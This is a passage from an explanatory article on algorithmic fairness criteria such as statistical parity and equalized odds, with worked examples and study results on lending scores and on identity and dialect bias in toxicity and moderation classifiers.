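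The bound also doesn't depend on group size. If group B supplied only 1% of comments, the filter could have a low overall error rate while misclassifying a large share of that group's comments. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall accuracy can hide a high error rate for a minority group.

They then tested the trade-off on the Adult income data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal summary of that person's data. The training rewarded the first network for making the second fail, and they varied the weight on that reward.

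| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap in positive-prediction rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Zhao and Gordon read this as confirming their theory, since the errors rise with the weight. But most of the gap went away for less than one extra percentage point of overall error. The bound doesn't explain even that increase. The ordinary model's error rates already added up to 27.5 points, well above the 19.7 that exact parity requires, so the theorem left room to remove the gap without any new errors. The expensive step was the last one, where the overall error rose by 3.5 points to shave 0.4 points off the gap. (Predicting a low income for everybody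 would be wrong about 25% of the time.)

### Equalizing error rates by post-processing

Equalized odds is easy to enforce when the groups share an ROC curve. The same point on the curve may correspond to a score of 0.5 in one group and 0.6 in the other, so each group may need its own cutoff to equalize the error rates. Enforcement is harder when the filter ranks one group's comments better than the other's, so that the curves differ.

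Hardt and colleagues worked out what to do in that case, starting with classifiers that give only a yes or a no. Suppose the filter still has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% on comments about group A, but on group B it catches only 60% of toxic comments, with the same FPR. The platform has no way to improve group B's predictions without a better model. It can, however, make group A's predictions worse by overriding some of them at random. It keeps 26 out of every 35 flags on comments about group A, drops the rest, and adds a flag to 1 in 35 of the comments that the filter let through. The rates become

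TPR = 0.8 × 26/35 + 0.2 × 1/35 = 60%

FPR = 0.1 × 26/35 + 0.9 × 1/35 = 10%

which are the same as group B's. Two such probabilities for each group describe every possible way of overriding a yes-or-no classifier, and finding the combination with the lowest cost is a small linear program, a type of optimization that computers solve almost instantly.

A score gives the platform more options. A single cutoff can reach any point on a group's ROC curve, and mixing two cutoffs can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the curve. To mix them, the platform flags every comment that scores above the higher cutoff, flags none below the lower one, and flags those in between at random with a fixed probability. The platform can therefore reach every point between the group's curve and the diagonal. Equalized odds requires the same point for both groups, so the platform must choose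 from the area where their two regions overlap. The upper edge of this overlap follows whichever group's curve is lower at each FPR, so a classifier with equal error rates can do no better than the score does for the group that is hardest to predict.

Equal opportunity is less demanding because it only requires the groups to have the same TPR. The platform picks a point at the same height on each group's ROC curve. It can do this with an ordinary cutoff for each group, without randomizing any decisions, so predictions for each group remain as accurate as that group's curve allows at that TPR.

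Unlike statistical parity, both of these require a labelled sample from each group to estimate the curves. The labels need only be available in aggregate, which helps with privacy. The operator also has to know each new case's group when making the decision, so the method can't be used where that information isn't collected. Whether the law allows the operator to use it is a separate question. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted classifier is close to the best that satisfies equalized odds. They add that being close to the best doesn't make it good in absolute terms.

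The method has become a standard first step in later work. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), for example, uses it to equalize error rates, then addresses the remaining conflict with equal positive predictive values by adjusting the stakes of being classified.

### The cost to a lender

Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, where a positive prediction means a loan. The US Federal Reserve had published the scores in summary form for four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black people. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best rates, and 18% of people with that score failed to pay some debt for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers treated this default rate as the break-even point, so lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as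 much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

They calculated how much profit a lender could make under five rules.

| Rule | Who qualifies | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | People above the break-even score for their own group | 100% |
| Race blind | People above one break-even score for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of each group's non-defaulters | 92.8% |
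| Equalized odds | The same share of each group's non-defaulters, and the same share of its defaulters | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | The same share of each group | 69.8% |

Among people who would have repaid, Black people were much less likely than others to get a loan under the first two rules, and more likely under statistical parity. Equal opportunity closes this gap by definition and costs the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what statistical parity costs.

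Equalized odds costs the lender 19.8% of its maximum profit, mainly because the score predicts default best for white applicants. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that accuracy to turn down more of the white applicants who would default. Equalized odds makes it lend to them as though the score were no more accurate for them than for the group it predicts worst. The lender also becomes more cautious, so applicants who would repay are slightly less likely to get a loan, whatever their group.

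The ranking of the rules is more informative than the percentages because the outcome is default on any account, not just the new loan. People with a score of 620 default on a given new loan only about 2% of the time. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because it better illustrates the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity. They count only the lender's profit, not what a loan or a refusal does to the applicant.

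### Is it fair to make predictions worse?

When the platform randomly dropped flags on comments about group A, it caught 180 toxic comments there instead of 240, and nothing changed for group B. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. It is one of the main objections to requiring equal error rates. The same thing happened in the experiments by Matsui Smola and Smola, where the best rule with equal error rates left the harder group's J unchanged and lowered the other group's to match.

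A version of the levelling-down objection applies to statistical parity. In the running example, enforcing it raises total errors from 130 to 160 in group A and from 110 to 170 in group B. But some people in each group gain, so the result is closer to a transfer that increases total errors than to pure levelling down.

Hardt and colleagues' main reply is that equalized odds changes the lender's incentives. Without it, a lender that maximizes profit has little reason to spend money on predicting a small group better, and the group's creditworthy members are refused loans as a result. Equalized odds moves the cost to the lender, because poor predictions for even a tiny group worsen its results for everybody, and the lender can fix this by collecting better data. Hardt and colleagues also regard post-processing as a last resort, for when better features and more data are no longer an option.

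This argument is much stronger for lending than for moderation. A lender loses money when its predictions get worse. When a platform leaves 60 more toxic comments up, most of the harm falls on the people those comments attack, and the platform may be barely affected. The credit study measures what each rule would cost a lender using the existing scores, but it has no data on whether lenders would improve those scores in response.

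A second reply is that the objection is strongest against people who value equal error rates because they lead to better outcomes. Someone can instead hold that a decision maker owes people with the same true label the same chance of each decision, whichever group they belong to, and wrongs them by breaking this rule even if nobody would gain from following it. This view seems most plausible when the decision maker caused the difference in error rates, for instance by training the filter mainly on comments about one group. But even then, it is odd to say that the platform makes amends to group B by ignoring correct predictions about group A.

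Another option is to ask which classifier people would choose if they didn't know their own group. They would have no reason to choose the random overriding, since it might hurt them and could never help. They might well accept more total errors to avoid much worse results for one group. This test doesn't lead to either criterion, though, because their choice would depend on how bad each kind of error is.

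The objection is therefore a good reason not to settle for randomly overriding predictions. It is a weaker argument against measuring error rates, since an operator who finds unequal rates can improve the model instead.

### Enforcing the criteria during training

An operator can avoid coin tosses by building the criterion into training. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

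total loss = prediction loss + λ × fairness gap

where λ sets how much the gap matters. For statistical parity, the gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions. For equal opportunity, it is the same difference, measured only among cases whose true label is positive. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, argue that a model trained with one of these penalties tends to do well on that criterion but can't be relied on for others. They propose comparing the whole distribution of predictions in each group instead of its average, and report better results on both criteria across four tabular datasets and one image dataset, with competitive accuracy.

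Zhao and Gordon's approach, which uses a second network trained to identify the group, pushes towards statistical parity. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to equalized odds by using two such networks, one for cases with a positive label and one for those with a negative label. The summaries may then reveal a person's group only as far as the true label does.

The largest recent experiment is by Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model is a network trained on a huge number of tables that can make predictions on a new one from a few labelled examples, without further training. They trained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 synthetic datasets. In each, they picked a random feature to stand in for the protected group and penalized the network for retaining information about it. A user then only has to mark which column holds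 the group. They tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from US census data, covering five outcomes (such as income, employment and commuting time), three group attributes (gender, age and race) and eight states.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in positive-prediction rates | Larger of the TPR and FPR gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model, no fairness training) | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 14.5 points |
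| XGBoost (decision trees) | 74.4% | 11.6 points | 14.4 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 13.4 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 9.8 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 points | 7.6 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| FairPFN (trained for a causal notion of fairness) | 69.0% | 4.3 points | 7.8 points |

Both gaps shrink together even though the two criteria conflict, probably because the ordinary models are far from satisfying either one. Unequal error rates usually add to the gap in positive-prediction rates, so making them more equal should reduce both gaps, and the conflict would appear only once the error rates are nearly equal. The conflict may be visible at the bottom of the table, where FairPFN and the strictest FairTFM are about equally accurate, but FairPFN is closer to statistical parity and FairTFM to equalized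 odds. These differences between averages are small, and the underlying results vary a lot. For most of the FairTFM results, the standard deviation is larger than the average gap itself.

Kenfack and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 2% to 11%, depending on the setting and the model they compare with. Part of the loss is unrelated to fairness, because they built FairTFM on a much simpler network than TabPFNv2.5. On ten of the tasks, a version of the same small network without the fairness training was about as accurate as FairTFM with λ = 0.7, and had larger gaps. A moderate reduction in both gaps may therefore be possible with almost no loss of accuracy. As in Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the last step narrows the gaps only slightly relative to the accuracy lost. Going from λ = 10 to λ = 25 lowers accuracy by 2.3 points and narrows each gap by 0.4 points.

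FairTFM doesn't let the user choose between the two criteria. Kenfack and colleagues compared it with exponentiated gradient, an older method that retrains a model for each task under a constraint the user chooses. On income data from Alabama, FairTFM did as well or better on error rates when the groups were men and women. Exponentiated gradient gave the better trade-off on error rates when the groups were younger and older people.

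A classifier's designer can also aim for several criteria at once if approximate equality is enough. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, start from the same regions under the ROC curves as Hardt and colleagues. They choose a point in each group's region so that the groups' positive-prediction rates, error rates and PPVs differ by no more than set tolerances, with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. They then change as few of the model's predictions as they can to reach those points. Their method met all three approximate criteria on COMPAS and on census income data, with a loss of accuracy close to the theoretical minimum.

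This doesn't contradict the proof that the criteria are incompatible, because the proof concerns exact equality. For example, Matsui Smola and Smola found the best rule with equal error rates on each of two datasets, COMPAS and Adult. A regulator that allowed a 5-point gap in positive-prediction rates would accept the rule for COMPAS, where prediction is poor for everybody, and reject the rule for Adult.

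## How do the two criteria come apart in toxicity detection?

The filter in the running example sorts comments by the group they mention, but a platform could also sort them by the group the commenter belongs to. Research on toxicity detection uses both definitions of "group", and papers don't always make clear which one they use. Equal flag rates can hurt a group under one definition and help it under the other.

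### Comments about a group and comments by its members

Suppose the platform removes every comment it flags. Each outcome then affects the group differently.

| | Comments that mention the group | Comments that its members write |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment removed | Members are spared some abuse | Members lose a comment that broke the rules |
| Toxic comment missed | Members stay exposed to abuse | The harm falls on whoever the comment attacks |
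| Harmless comment removed | Discussion of the group shrinks | Members lose a comment that broke no rule |

In the running example, enforcing statistical parity moved 70 flags from group A to group B. If the comments are about group A, that group loses protection, although it attracts more abuse. If members of group A wrote the comments, they keep 70 more of them, and the 50 toxic ones harm other people. Group B's writers lose 70 more comments, 65 of them harmless.

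Comments about a group and comments by its members overlap because people often write about groups they belong to. A filter that removes "I am a gay man" removes a comment about gay men written by one of them. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) note in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* that a biased model may censor some writers too much and protect some readers too little.

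Researchers can identify the groups a comment mentions by searching for words such as "gay" or "Muslim", or by asking raters which groups it refers to. They rarely know who wrote the comment, so when they study authors, they mostly use dialect as a stand-in for race. This is imprecise because many African Americans don't write in African American English and some people who do aren't African American.

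### How often are comments about each group toxic?

In real data, base rates differ between the groups that comments mention. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million comments from online forums, now called Civil Comments, with their paper *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The team worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service. Crowd workers rated every comment for toxicity, and for 450,000 comments they also marked which identities from a list were mentioned.

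The last column below shows what the filter from the running example would flag if it had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% for every group.

| Comments that mention | Number | Rated toxic | Flagged under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone or no one (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% | 15.6% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% | 24.9% |
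| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% | 25.9% |
| Gay people | 10,997 | 28.4% | 29.9% |

The share of comments rated toxic is 14.7 points higher among those that mention gay people than among those that mention women. With the filter's J of 0.7, equalized odds implies a gap in flag rates of 0.7 × 14.7 = 10.3 points. The base rates differ by only 1.3 points between comments that mention men and those that mention women, so the gap in flag rates would be under one point and the two criteria would hardly conflict.

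Statistical parity would require the platform to close the 10.3-point gap in flag rates. If it lowered the flag rate for comments about gay people to 19.6%, it would flag about 2,150 of them. Raters marked about 3,120 as toxic, so at least 970 toxic comments, or 31%, would stay up even if every flag were correct. Under equalized odds, the filter misses 20%. If the platform instead raised the flag rate for comments about women to 29.9%, it would have to flag at least 19% of the harmless comments about women, compared with 10% under equalized odds.

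These base rates are specific to this collection. Borkan and colleagues preselected some comments with a model trained to find mentions of identities, so that raters would see enough such comments. A comment can mention several groups, and comments that mention heterosexual people probably often mention gay people too. The formula for the gap still works when groups overlap. The ratings are the raters' opinions, which can be biased.

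### Tests on template sentences

The first widely used test of identity bias avoided the problem of unequal base rates by making them equal. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and found that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

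This happened because the network learned from its training data to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. The word appeared in 3% of toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. In a separate test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also held in training, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005).

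To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates, half of them toxic and half harmless. They inserted each of a long list of identity terms into every template, producing 77,000 examples. One harmless template was "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and one toxic template declared hatred of all members of a group. Every term appeared in the same sentences, so the base rate of toxicity was 50% for each.

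Because the groups have equal base rates on the templates, their error rates must differ if their flag rates differ, and can differ even if their flag rates are equal.

Dixon and colleagues measured error rates, citing equalized odds as their inspiration. They added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, and did the same for false negative rates. They then compared the original model with one trained with 4,620 extra harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. They also trained a control model with the same number of random extra passages.

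| Total distance from the overall rate | Original | Random passages | Balanced passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| False negative rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

Each total presumably covers all ten training runs of the model, because the distances for 51 terms, each at most 1, can't add up to more than 51 in a single run. If so, the average term's FPR was about 15 points from the overall rate before the fix and 10 points after it. The fix hardly changed how well the model ranked ordinary comments by toxicity.

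Dixon and colleagues also point out that the same biased scores can harm different people, depending on how a website uses them. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, it harms people who want to discuss being gay. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and everyone else waits longer.

### From templates to real comments

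Template sentences are simple, and real comments about different groups don't have equal base rates of toxicity. This difference caused problems for pinned AUC, one of Dixon and colleagues' own measures. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Pinned AUC calculates this on a mix of comments about one group and an equal number from the whole dataset. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), members of the same team reported that it doesn't measure bias reliably when the share of toxic comments differs between groups. If nearly all the comments about a group are toxic, mistakes on its few harmless ones barely affect the result.

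Borkan and colleagues proposed measures that compare toxic comments with harmless ones, regardless of how many there are of each. One measure is the probability that a toxic comment about other people scores higher than a harmless comment about a given group. On template sentences, an early version of Perspective scored 0.43 on this measure for the word "homosexual", so harmless sentences containing the word outscored toxic sentences about other people more than half the time. Among sentences containing the word, however, the model ranked toxic above harmless almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. A single cutoff would wrongly flag far more harmless sentences about gay people than about others, while a separate cutoff for sentences about gay people would nearly solve the problem.

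A later version, trained with Dixon and colleagues' method, raised the 0.43 to 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to those under 100 characters, which the method had targeted. The two versions were much closer across comments of all lengths. Real comments also revealed more bias than the templates did, and scores shifted upward most for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people.

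Borkan and colleagues based their definition of bias on equalized odds. Statistical parity would have rejected even a perfect model on the same data.

### Tweets by dialect

Two studies from 2019 looked at authors instead. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, then ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets by two sets of users. An existing language model, built from tweet locations and US census data, had identified 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in a style associated with Black neighbourhoods, and 14.5 million by users whose style it associated with white neighbourhoods. The paper calls these tweets black-aligned and white-aligned.

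| Who labelled the training tweets | Label predicted | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| US crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| US crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| A university team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| International crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
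| International crowd workers | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |

Davidson and colleagues' null hypothesis was statistical parity, meaning that a tweet's chance of getting a label doesn't depend on its author's race. The classifiers violated it in nearly every test. The researchers could not test equalized odds because nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse. They acknowledge that the gaps might partly reflect real differences in how often the two groups of users wrote abusive tweets.

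To reduce that possibility, they repeated the test on tweets that shared a keyword. Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets containing a spelling of the n-word that many Black people use casually, the classifier trained on the US crowd workers' labels predicted hate speech for 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned ones. It predicted "offensive" for 42% and 35%, respectively. Equalized odds requires comparing tweets with the same true label, and comparing tweets with the same keyword is a rough substitute for that.

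Under equalized odds, the gap between two groups' flag rates can't exceed the gap between their true rates of abuse. The classifier trained on the international crowd workers' labels called 9.8 percentage points more of the black-aligned tweets abusive, so equalized odds would require the true share of abusive tweets to be at least 9.8 points higher among them. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. That estimate covers Twitter as a whole, so the rate could be higher among a small set of users, but a gap that large seems very unlikely. The classifier almost certainly failed equalized odds too.

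Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured the error rates directly. They trained a neural network on each of the two crowd-worker datasets and tested each network on labelled tweets it had not seen. The same language model classified each tweet as African American English (AAE) or white-aligned English.

| | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
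| **Trained on the US crowd workers' labels** | | |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Called offensive, among tweets without that label | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Called harmless, among tweets labelled offensive or hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| **Trained on the international crowd workers' labels** | | |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Called abusive, among tweets without that label | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Called harmless, among tweets labelled abusive, hateful or spam | 4.2% | 30.5% |

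Both networks wrongly flagged AAE tweets more than five times as often as white-aligned ones, and both missed fewer of the AAE tweets that raters had marked as bad. Both differences raise the flag rate for AAE tweets. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy. The first network was more accurate on AAE, probably because raters had marked most AAE tweets in that dataset as offensive, so a network that flagged nearly all of them would be right most of the time.

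Sap and colleagues then compared flag rates on tweets without labels. The first network flagged 38.7% of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 18.5% of white-aligned ones. For tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, the figures were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. The researchers interpreted these gaps as bias by assuming, as they state in a footnote, that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average. Under that assumption, both criteria indicate bias here, although the false positive rates depend on labels from raters who may have misjudged harmless AAE tweets.

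### Swapping the identity word

Another approach, counterfactual token fairness, replaces one identity word in a comment with another and measures how much the toxicity score changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They found that a toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The scores for "Muslim", "Jewish" and "Christian" in the same sentence were 0.46, 0.28 and 0.04. On short harmless comments, the average change was 0.14.

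A swap test scores the same sentences for every group, changing only the group mentioned, and needs no labels. If the score never changes, every group has the same flag rate, so the classifier satisfies statistical parity on these sentences. It also satisfies equalized odds on them if the swap never changes whether a comment is toxic.

Changing the identity term in a comment sometimes changes whether the comment is toxic. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Changing "black power" to "white power" can turn a harmless comment into a toxic one. Garg, Perot and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. A model that gives both versions in such a pair the same score must get one of them wrong at any cutoff. Requiring equal scores can therefore remove protection from the group that faces the insult, much as statistical parity does for the more-attacked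 group in the running example.

Researchers tried three ways to make the model pass the swap test. The first, called blindness, replaced every identity word with a single placeholder. The second added training comments with the identity words swapped. The third penalized the model during training whenever a swap changed its score.

| Model | Average change in score after a swap | Gap in FPR | Gap in TPR |
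|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.140 | 8.4 points | 8.2 points |
| Placeholder for every identity word | 0.000 | 3.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Extra comments with swapped words | 0.127 | 6.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Weak penalty | 0.071 | 5.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Strong penalty | 0.002 | 4.1 points | 11.2 points |

The gaps in the last two columns are averages over pairs of identity terms in real comments. The models that passed the swap test almost perfectly came closer to equalized odds on FPRs but moved further from it on TPRs. A weak penalty improved all three measures but left half of the original score change.

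The researchers then looked at 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught and the strongly penalized one missed. For 27 of them, about a third, a different identity word would have changed whether the comment was toxic. This was true of none of the 20 comments where the penalized model did better.

The swap test and equalized odds can also give different results when every swap is symmetric. Garg, Perot and colleagues describe a case where two groups never come up in the same contexts. A model could satisfy equalized odds by being right about every real comment and still score the swapped versions badly because it never had to learn them. A model that ignores identity words would pass the swap test, but it could violate equalized odds if it were much worse at judging the topics that come up with one group. Swaps can also produce unnatural sentences, as when "Jews go to temple" becomes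 "Christians go to temple."

### Audits of commercial moderation services

Companies have replaced most of the systems in these studies, so the reported numbers are out of date. Chance and Chang, whose audit is described below, note that Google has deprecated Perspective API and that platforms are turning to large language models. Later audits have mostly continued to compare error rates across groups.

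In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google's cloud division and Jigsaw, with about five million queries in 2024. They compared comments that mention eight groups and explicitly based the comparison on equalized odds. They balanced the data so that half of each group's comments were hateful.

The most extreme result came from Google's service on a set of mostly machine-written, subtle hate speech. Of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, the service flagged 385. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones (92.5%), compared with 39.1% of harmless texts in the whole dataset, which violates equalized odds. The service also violated statistical parity, because it flagged 96% of the texts about Jewish people and about 52% of all texts.

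This agreement results from the balanced design and may not hold on a platform where some groups attract more abuse than others. Hartmann and colleagues note another problem with their comparison. If one group's comments include more borderline cases, its error rates will be higher even if the service treats every group alike.

They therefore also ran a swap test with 34 pairs of neutral identity words. On every service, sentences about LGBTQIA+ people got higher hate scores than the same sentences about the majority group, with the largest effect for "gay". Sentences about Latinx people mostly got slightly lower scores than sentences about white people. The two methods gave conflicting results for Google's service on texts about Muslims. The service was very poor at separating hateful from harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping the identity word changed its scores much less than the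 researchers had expected. They suggest it may have been reacting to related words, such as "Islam", which the swap left unchanged.

The services also missed a lot of abuse that avoided slurs. On the machine-written texts, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless examples but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. An audit comparing only false positive rates would have made it look best of the five.

### Recent audits by dialect and language

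*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested software that detects emotions in text, rather than hate speech, using labels from African American raters fluent in AAE. SpanEmo, a popular model, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on tweets in General American English and 60% on tweets in AAE. The researchers also found that models predicted more anger in tweets from neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). This second comparison is closer to statistical parity, and on its own it could not separate the models' errors from real differences in mood.

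*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) audited the filters that stop image generators from producing harmful pictures. The researchers took 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless, and had a language model rewrite each one in five other varieties of English, so every dialect had the same base rate, 48%. They compared TPRs and FPRs, as equalized odds requires. The last column below adds the flag rates that follow from their figures.

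| Filter and dialect | TPR | FPR | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NSFW-T (open-source classifier)** | | | |
| Standard American English | 71.6% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| AAVE | 88.1% | 32.4% | 59.1% |
| Chicano English | 76.1% | 43.8% | 59.3% |
| **LatentGuard (compares prompts with harmful concepts)** | | | |
| Standard American English | 37.3% | 3.8% | 19.9% |
| AAVE | 52.4% | 8.1% | 29.4% |
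| Chicano English | 45.2% | 2.8% | 23.2% |

By both criteria, NSFW-T treats AAVE and Chicano English differently from standard English, but the criteria give different results when the two dialects are compared with each other. The shares of prompts it flagged in the two dialects were within 0.2 points of each other, so it nearly satisfied statistical parity. It did not satisfy equalized odds, because its FPR, the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged, was 44% for Chicano English and 32% for AAVE, and its TPR was 12 points lower for Chicano English.

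OpenAI's moderation service had the opposite problem. It caught 30.0% of toxic prompts in standard English, but 3.1 points fewer in AAVE and 4.6 points fewer in Jamaican English. It almost never flagged harmless prompts in standard English. If only 5% of real prompts were toxic, a 4.6-point drop in the TPR would lower the flag rate by about 0.2 points, which few audits of flag rates would detect. The drop also gives dialect speakers slightly more freedom to generate harmful images, so any harm falls on other people, not on dialect speakers as authors.

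Kim and colleagues checked whether the gaps arose only because the filters were confused by unusual text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until, according to a separate model, the prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The typos did not reproduce the dialect gaps, which were up to 28 points larger. The researchers also tested OpenAI's service on German and Arabic prompts, comparing the standard languages with Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic. The service again caught fewer toxic prompts in the regional varieties, although this was a small test of one filter. Retraining NSFW-T with equal numbers of examples from each dialect removed most of its gaps. A language model wrote the dialect prompts. The researchers translated them back and found almost no change in meaning or toxicity, but that doesn't show that speakers would write this way.

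### Language models and reclaimed slurs

The difference between the group a comment mentions and the group its author belongs to is hardest to handle when the comment's meaning depends on who wrote it. Some communities have reclaimed slurs that others use against them, so the same sentence can be friendly from a member and abusive from an outsider. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how language models deal with this using 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, against Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author was also a member. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, which a moderator should leave up.

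The researchers tested four models built for moderation and four general-purpose ones, all from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better. For each of the three slurs, they measured accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which here measures agreement with the community's judgments and is zero at the level expected by chance. Agreement was poor for all three slurs and worst for the n-word, where kappa was negative for nearly every model. A negative kappa means that the TPR is lower than the FPR, so these models were more likely to flag a reclaimed use as abuse than an abusive one.

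For all three slurs, WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every abusive one. Its TPRs, FPRs and flag rates were therefore close to 100% in every group. It came close to satisfying both statistical parity and equalized odds because it couldn't tell the two kinds of post apart. Its accuracy of 37% was the worst in the audit, but neither criterion would have revealed this. Its makers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, not posts like these.

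Some systems accept a written policy as part of the prompt, and Chance and Chang tried adding definitions of reclaimed and abusive use. For ShieldGemma, a Google model, they added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. Its average estimate that a post was a violation fell by 13 points for reclaimed posts and by 6 points for abusive ones, so the model spared more reclaimed posts but was also more likely to miss abuse. The definitions helped some models and made others worse, including Llama 3. Definitions also don't identify a post's author, and every post in this test was assumed to be by a member of the community.

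## What happens when the labels are biased or missing?

A check for equalized odds compares a filter's predictions with annotators' labels, which can be wrong. If annotators make more mistakes about one group than about another, a filter can copy their mistakes and still pass the check.

### When annotators over-report toxicity in one group

Suppose group A and group B each write 1,000 comments, and 100 in each group are toxic. Annotators correctly label all of these as toxic, but they also mark 100 harmless comments by group A as toxic, perhaps because they misread the group's dialect. The recorded base rates are then 20% for group A and 10% for group B, although the true rate is 10% for both.

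A filter trained on these labels has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, measured against the recorded labels. It satisfies equalized odds, and it flags 24% of group A's comments and 17% of group B's. Suppose it flags the mislabelled comments at the same rate as others labelled toxic, which is 80 of the 100.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
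| Mislabelled harmless comments flagged | 80 of 100 | none exist |
| Other harmless comments flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| FPR on recorded labels | 10% | 10% |
| FPR on true labels | 17.8% | 10% |
| PPV on recorded labels | 67% | 47% |
| PPV on true labels | 33% | 47% |

Group A's harmless comments are flagged at nearly twice the rate of group B's. The recorded labels also make the flags on group A look more reliable than those on group B, even though two thirds of the flags on group A are wrong.

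Statistical parity detects the problem because the 7-point gap in flag rates is visible without any labels. But if the annotators were right and group A did write 200 toxic comments, the filter would still flag the same 240 and 170 comments, and an auditor would calculate the same figures from the records. The filter's true error rates would then be equal, and the parity check would raise a false alarm. Neither criterion can distinguish these two situations, so somebody has to reread the 100 disputed comments.

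Parity is also more useful for detecting the problem than for fixing it. If the platform applies the strict cutoff from the earlier ROC example to group A (a TPR of 63% and an FPR of 7% on recorded labels), it flags 18% of the group's comments, close to group B's 17%. But it catches only 63 of group A's 100 toxic comments and still flags 119 of its 900 harmless ones, or 13%. The filter still doesn't distinguish the mislabelled comments from the toxic ones, so the stricter cutoff removes flags from both.

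### When a fair filter fails the test

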